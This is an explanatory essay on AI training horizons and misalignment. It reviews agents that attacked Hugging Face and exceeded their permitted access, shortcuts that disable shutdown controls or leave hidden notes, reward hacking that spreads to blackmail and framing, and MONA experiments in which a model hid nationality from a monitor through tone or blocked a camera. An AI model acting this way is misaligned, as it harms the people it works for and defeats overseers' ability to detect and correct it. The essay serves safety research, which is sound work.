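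Training might explain this, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If training rewarded a whole group for its joint result, it would have reinforced helping other agents in the group. The incentivized episode, in Carlsmith's sense, would then cover the group, much as the agent in Krueger's experiment learned to give points to the next day's agent. Alternatively, the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, or come to care about the group's success for its own sake. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings can't distinguish between these explanations.

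The incident is a clear case of power-seeking, because the agents acquired access that their task did not permit. They didn't need distant goals to do this, since they had days to use whatever they gained and apparently expected little risk from people. The incident also weakens Redwood's hope that copies which each want their own reward will have little reason to cooperate. These agents cooperated on a large scale. A few considered alerting people, but METR found none that tried.

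### When no permitted route works

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which may have strongly influenced their behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the effect of a blocked route on ten models, using seven realistic computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which broke the rules in most versions. In one task, a service was about to run out of money, and the agent could ask for a budget extension or take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

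The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Each of the eight versions of the tasks had 210 attempts, so this increase amounts to 33 extra cases, more than a third of the total. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

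These tasks were short, and longer ones give a model more chances to get stuck. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of work has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end, where no permitted approach works. The model would reach a dead end in 2% of one-hour tasks but 55% of 40-hour tasks. It would then take many more forbidden shortcuts on the longer tasks, even if it were no more willing to take one at a dead end.

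### Misconduct that spreads from short tasks

Short training can also lead to misconduct far outside the tasks a model trained on. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway. The training took only 24 updates, and the researchers repeated it five times. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

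The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, a model works for a trading firm that will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can frame somebody. In another, it can use blackmail to block a new system that would detect misbehaviour. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse on a combined measure of ten kinds of misconduct. Misconduct did not increase in models that never learned to cheat or in models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

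A small change to the training prompt prevented most of the spread from cheating to other misconduct. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that hadn't learned to. The reward and episode length were unchanged, so they alone did not determine how the models learned to behave elsewhere. How the models interpreted cheating evidently mattered too.

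The researchers also tried to teach models in advance that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, using about 56,000 artificial documents. The models then expressed approval of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to reward hack, they became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Their combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The models' stated views of reward hacking were therefore a poor guide to how learning it would change them.

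This is a problem for the step in Shah's argument where a model rewarded for deception simply learns to score well by the end of the episode. These models learned something much broader, though not necessarily a long-term goal. Hubinger's worry that reinforcement learning might accidentally bring out a harmful character from the pretraining data fits the behaviour at least as well as a long-term goal does, since a model acting like a dishonest person would both cheat on tests and frame colleagues. The tests of misconduct also used invented scenarios, and a model may behave differently when the stakes are real.

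### More reinforcement learning, fewer power-seeking answers

The amount of reinforcement learning might matter as well as task length. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from different points in its training. The reinforcement learning used tasks whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Each copy responded to the same 76 scenarios, in which it could argue for actions such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. A second AI model judged the responses.

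| Point in training | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation of example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing such a response and 3 began to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, the rate for a larger version of the model also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

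The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at step 200. The final figure may also be too low. The researchers stopped every response after 1,024 tokens, and reinforcement learning often makes a model reason for longer, so later versions of the model may have been cut off before they wrote anything the judge would count. The study measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

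Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the buffer argument, in which more reinforcement learning is enough to make a model more power-seeking. The full argument also includes the length of the tasks and how much general problem-solving they require as factors, and this training was limited in both. Testing the model only at step 200 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### A wrong goal or a hot mess

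If a long task goes wrong because the model has a bad goal, its failures should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether they do. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the error that changes from attempt to attempt. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's *error-incoherence*. This ratio is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its failures follow no pattern.

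For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its average error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so failures count as pure bias on a test the model never passes and as mostly incoherent on one it usually passes.

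The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, their failures became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but often less coherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

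When a model only has to answer a question, averaging several independent answers easily removes some of the incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, incoherence is 75%, and averaging four answers lowers it to 43%. In a long task, the model usually can't undo its actions and average several attempts. Small random differences early in a run can also lead to very different results later.

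Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to steadily pursue a wrong goal. Their result supports this for tasks where developers have specified the right goal. It provides little evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers believe the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful errors. They worry that where the reward is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

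The measure also concerns results, not aims. A model that always fails a test because it doesn't know a programming language has the same measured bias as one that always fails it deliberately. A model may also pursue one goal by many unreliable methods. The Hugging Face agents tried many different schemes, most of which failed, but nearly all the agents whose motives METR classified were interested in the scorer. Their results could look incoherent even though their aim was fairly consistent.

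### Separating length from everything that comes with it

A developer that wants a model to do longer tasks usually starts from a more capable model, gives it more reinforcement learning and lets it run for longer. Each of these changes can lead to more rule breaches without changing the model's goals. A run ends in a breach only if the model reaches a dead end, is willing to take a forbidden route, and can find one. In an invented example, the chances of these three conditions are 2%, 50% and 2% for an older model, so 0.02% of its runs end in a breach. For a newer model on longer tasks, the chances are 55%, 50% and 40%, so 11% of its runs end in a breach. That is 550 times the older model's rate, although the newer model is no more willing to break a rule.

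Researchers could isolate the effect of episode length on behaviour by training copies of one model on episodes of different lengths. The same experiment would show where long-task ability comes from. Researchers would compare copies of about equal ability on tasks with the same forbidden shortcuts. To test whether the models have goals beyond the episode, they would also need situations in which a model could give up some of its score for a benefit that arrives after the episode ends. The Hugging Face agents faced choices a little like this, but nobody controlled what they believed or what their training had rewarded.

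So far, Christiano's prediction that models will learn to satisfy whatever judges them fits the results better than Ngo's hope that a general motive to follow instructions will win out. The Hugging Face agents knew what their instructions permitted and usually went beyond that anyway. Shah's expectation of limited aims also holds up fairly well for these agents, since most of them were trying to pass an evaluation. But this is less reassuring than he suggests, because hundreds of agents attacked another company to achieve that limited aim.

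Carlsmith's suspicion that training on month-long episodes encourages goals lasting beyond the month is still untested, because none of these studies compared models trained on episodes that long. Hubinger's prediction about training on tasks such as running a company is also untested, because the controlled experiments here trained models on terminal commands, coding problems and questions with checkable answers.

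## Keeping the trained horizon short on purpose

Nobody yet knows whether training on month-long episodes gives models goals that extend beyond the month. A developer who wants to avoid that risk could keep the training horizon short and still ask the model for long-range results. An overseer would reward each step based on the results it seems likely to lead to, and what actually happened later would never affect the reward.

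### Two ways to grade the same code

Suppose a company trains an AI to write software for its online shop. With an outcome reward, the company deploys the code and bases the reward on crashes and customer comments in the first hour. With process-based supervision, an engineer reads the code and the AI's explanation, and rewards what looks sound before anyone runs the code.

Running the code catches faults that no reader would notice, which matters more as the AI's work becomes harder to follow. But code can also make the first hour look good by hiding crashes, deleting complaints or misreporting the server load, so an outcome reward encourages all of these. A faked log can't fool an engineer who never looks at it, but a persuasive explanation might.

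Rewarding individual steps doesn't by itself keep the horizon short. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over the whole episode, so the AI may accept slightly less reward early on to get more later. Some step rewards are also predictions of the final outcome, such as those from a value function trained on finished tasks.

### How MONA rewards a step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper with Rohin Shah as senior author, propose a method that closes both routes. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training algorithm adjusts each action according to a single number:

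r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate result, such as whether the code runs, and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The algorithm ignores rewards for all later steps, as if the discount rate γ were zero. The overseer is allowed to spend months researching a forecast, but not to check what the action led to.

In an invented example, an AI first writes an online shop's error log and then a new checkout page. It gets more reward for the page when the log records fewer errors.

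| First step | Reward for the log | Reward for the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thorough log | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| A log that misses most errors | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the bad log because its total reward is higher. MONA favours the thorough log because it compares only the overseer's ratings, which are 0.8 for the thorough log and 0.5 for the bad one. The overseer only has to find the bad log less useful, and can do so without working out the trick. If the overseer mistakenly gave the bad log 0.85, MONA would favour it too.

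Farquhar and colleagues call a scheme like this, which needs at least two steps to work, multi-step reward hacking. They prove that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step, so MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. They assume that people can check one step more reliably than a long sequence, and that a single step usually does less harm. The method only works if the developer makes the steps small enough to check.

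### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing those tests. Another model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA on the same rewards wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had held back. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

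In the second test, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored nearly 1, though the monitor found almost no mentions of nationality. This model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely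 changed.

The third test was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera first could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original team's published data. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that cheated every time at the start of training. But MONA's forecasts came from a correct solution that the researchers had already computed, which a developer wouldn't have for a real job.

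### Whose forecast?

The source of the forecast mattered a great deal. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the forecast. The cheating came back because the model in training learned which tone would sway the frozen one. A prediction market could fail similarly. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would reward the summary without knowing why they expected it to score well.

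Filan (2025), in episode 43 of AXRP, suggested to David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, that overseers with middling foresight are the most dangerous. An overseer who can't foresee the payoff from a trick won't reward the preparations for it, and one who understands the trick will reject them. The danger comes from an overseer who foresees large profits from a new corporate structure but not the shady dealing that produces them. Lindner thought this unlikely when a person thinks through the consequences, and more likely with a prediction market, but he had no general method for producing a safe forecast.

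Richard Ngo objected that an overseer might read the first paragraph of a book, expect a bestseller, and fail to notice that the book will become propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that a model could get the highest reward by exploiting such mistakes, but thought training was unlikely to produce such a model, because every step on the way would also have to look good to the overseer.

This answer is weaker for a model that already has long-term goals and can plan around its overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that a model might choose a step that commits its future self to its own goals, even though training doesn't reward it. MONA's forecasts could even encourage distant goals because they reward short episodes for their expected long-term results, as in Carlsmith's second case.

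### People in charge of short-term AI

Developers would have less need for AI that plans over years if people could do that planning themselves. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that humanity would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were far more useful than short-term AI in several key fields, and they doubt that it would be.

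Barak and Edelman's main reason is that intelligence helps less as the horizon grows. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks further out until a simple rule does just as well. If business and politics are similar, a brilliant ten-year strategy may be worth little more than a sensible one. Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2. One commenter replied that these scores are almost no evidence, because executives also depend on experience and companies don't choose them perfectly.

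The weather comparison also leaves out that a chief executive can revise the plan every week, and so doesn't have to predict the next ten years in one go. An AI that revised it faster and better might gain a lot over ten years even if nobody could forecast that far. The human chief executive would also limit how much the first firm could speed up.

Barak and Edelman also argue that short-term training is unlikely to produce long-term goals. They give the example of an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. If training rewards each task separately, they see no grounds for worrying that it would accept a low reward for one faulty test to collect high rewards later. Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment fits this view. The model wrote useless tests when one episode covered both steps, and stopped when the algorithm treated them separately. But Krueger's experiment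 is a reason for caution, because an agent learned to help the next day's agent even though its designers had called each day a separate episode.

Part of the essay is out of date. When Barak and Edelman wrote it, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, so developers seemed likely to stay with short-term objectives anyway. Developers now train agents on tasks that take hours.

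### Problems that surface later

One reply in the comments describes how a company could start with short-term training and be drawn into longer horizons:

1. The company rewards code for its first-hour results, because reading the code misses too much.
2. Some of the AI's code earns reward by faking reports or hiding faults.
3. Weeks later, staff notice that customers aren't coming back, and they train the AI against such cases.
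4. The AI learns either to stop tampering or to tamper only in ways that staff won't discover later.

If the AI learns to avoid discovery, it cares about what people will find out in several weeks, even though the company wanted only an hour's work from it. Correcting problems that surface after a year could extend its concern to a year. Selection could have the same effect. If 95 of 100 AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5 have long-term goals and behave well for now, the company will keep the 5. The commenter's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same methods.

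Another participant doubted that companies would let this happen, because a dishonest AI would hurt its own employer, much as a dishonest accountant does, and some of the tampering would be discovered. A third replied that companies would take the cheapest fix that made the visible problem disappear, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

The drift depends on staff turning late discoveries into rewards, which MONA forbids. A developer could instead use these discoveries only for testing, never for training. But it would be hard to stop engineers from learning from past failures when they judge new code, and each lesson would bring some information about outcomes back into training. This influence is much weaker than a direct reward, and is probably acceptable if the engineers understand why the earlier code failed.

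### Safety research without long-term goals

The research needed to make AI safe may not require AI with long-term goals, even if companies want such AI. Carlsmith thinks much of this research consists of tasks that people and other AI systems can check fairly soon, such as running short experiments, finding bugs, testing security and drafting papers.

Some safety work might need a long plan that people couldn't devise themselves. Carlsmith uses an example to argue that an AI with only short-term goals could still help. Someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only about the reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps and the AI can't seize control of the reward, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion.

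If the person is a poor judge, Carlsmith expects the AI to produce plans that look good but don't work, which is less alarming than plans designed to give the AI power. But he accepts that some safety tasks may be too hard for people even to check, and that developers may be unable to make a model's goals short-term. Someone could also easily turn an AI with short-term goals into a long-term planner, for example by writing a program that carries out its suggestions automatically. Carlsmith thinks people may well train AI with long-term goals anyway.

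### Restricting long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues call for government regulation in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning, and long-term planning agents more generally, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, since an agent that understands it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

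The argument about testing looks stronger in 2026, because OpenAI's tests before deployment didn't reveal that its long-running model tended to work around restrictions. However, persistence explains that behaviour at least as well as deception does.

A rule to keep trained horizons short would be hard to write. If it limited the length of training episodes, it would miss a model that trains on two-hour tasks and then works for weeks by summarising its progress. If it limited what finished models can do, it would also cover the short-term AI that Barak and Edelman, as well as Carlsmith, hope to rely on, since a simple program can chain short answers into a long project. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes looking at the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. This would cover the model that works for weeks, but to learn what training had rewarded,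 regulators would also need labs to report their episode lengths and rewards.

### What a short horizon costs

In theory, how much ability a MONA agent loses depends on how well the overseer can forecast the results of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if each forecast is the result an expert would get by taking over after that step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because it chooses the step from which the expert would get the best result. With perfect forecasts, it does as well as any agent could. It can't learn a plan whose value the overseer doesn't recognise.

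The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players but proved brilliant. Filan thought the example overstated the drawback, since commentators found the move strange but soon took it seriously. Some opening moves that AI has discovered make sense to people only after about ten more moves, in a game of around 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement of each move and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and expected overseers to get more from AI than they could produce themselves, because judging a research proposal is much easier than thinking of one.

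Existing measurements provide little evidence of how much performance MONA would lose in realistic work. In the loan task, MONA earned about 0.6 points less reward, but all of the extra reward without MONA came from information the model wasn't supposed to use. In the coding task, MONA produced better programs. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts in the camera task with those of a simple learned overseer. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran most settings only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

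None of these experiments compared MONA with outcome rewards on work that takes a current model hours or days, and the original team has moved on to other projects. In the discussion of their blog post, the team advised developers not to use MONA yet because serious reward hacking was still rare. They gave this advice before hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was scored.

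Developers have strong reasons to reward outcomes. Under MONA, an overseer of Cursor's coding model would have to guess which details in the model's summaries will matter fifty turns later, a guess that Cursor's outcome reward doesn't require. If outcome rewards produce noticeably better agents, a developer that gives them up will lose customers to rivals that keep them, unless those customers care enough about tampering to stay or the law restricts its rivals too.
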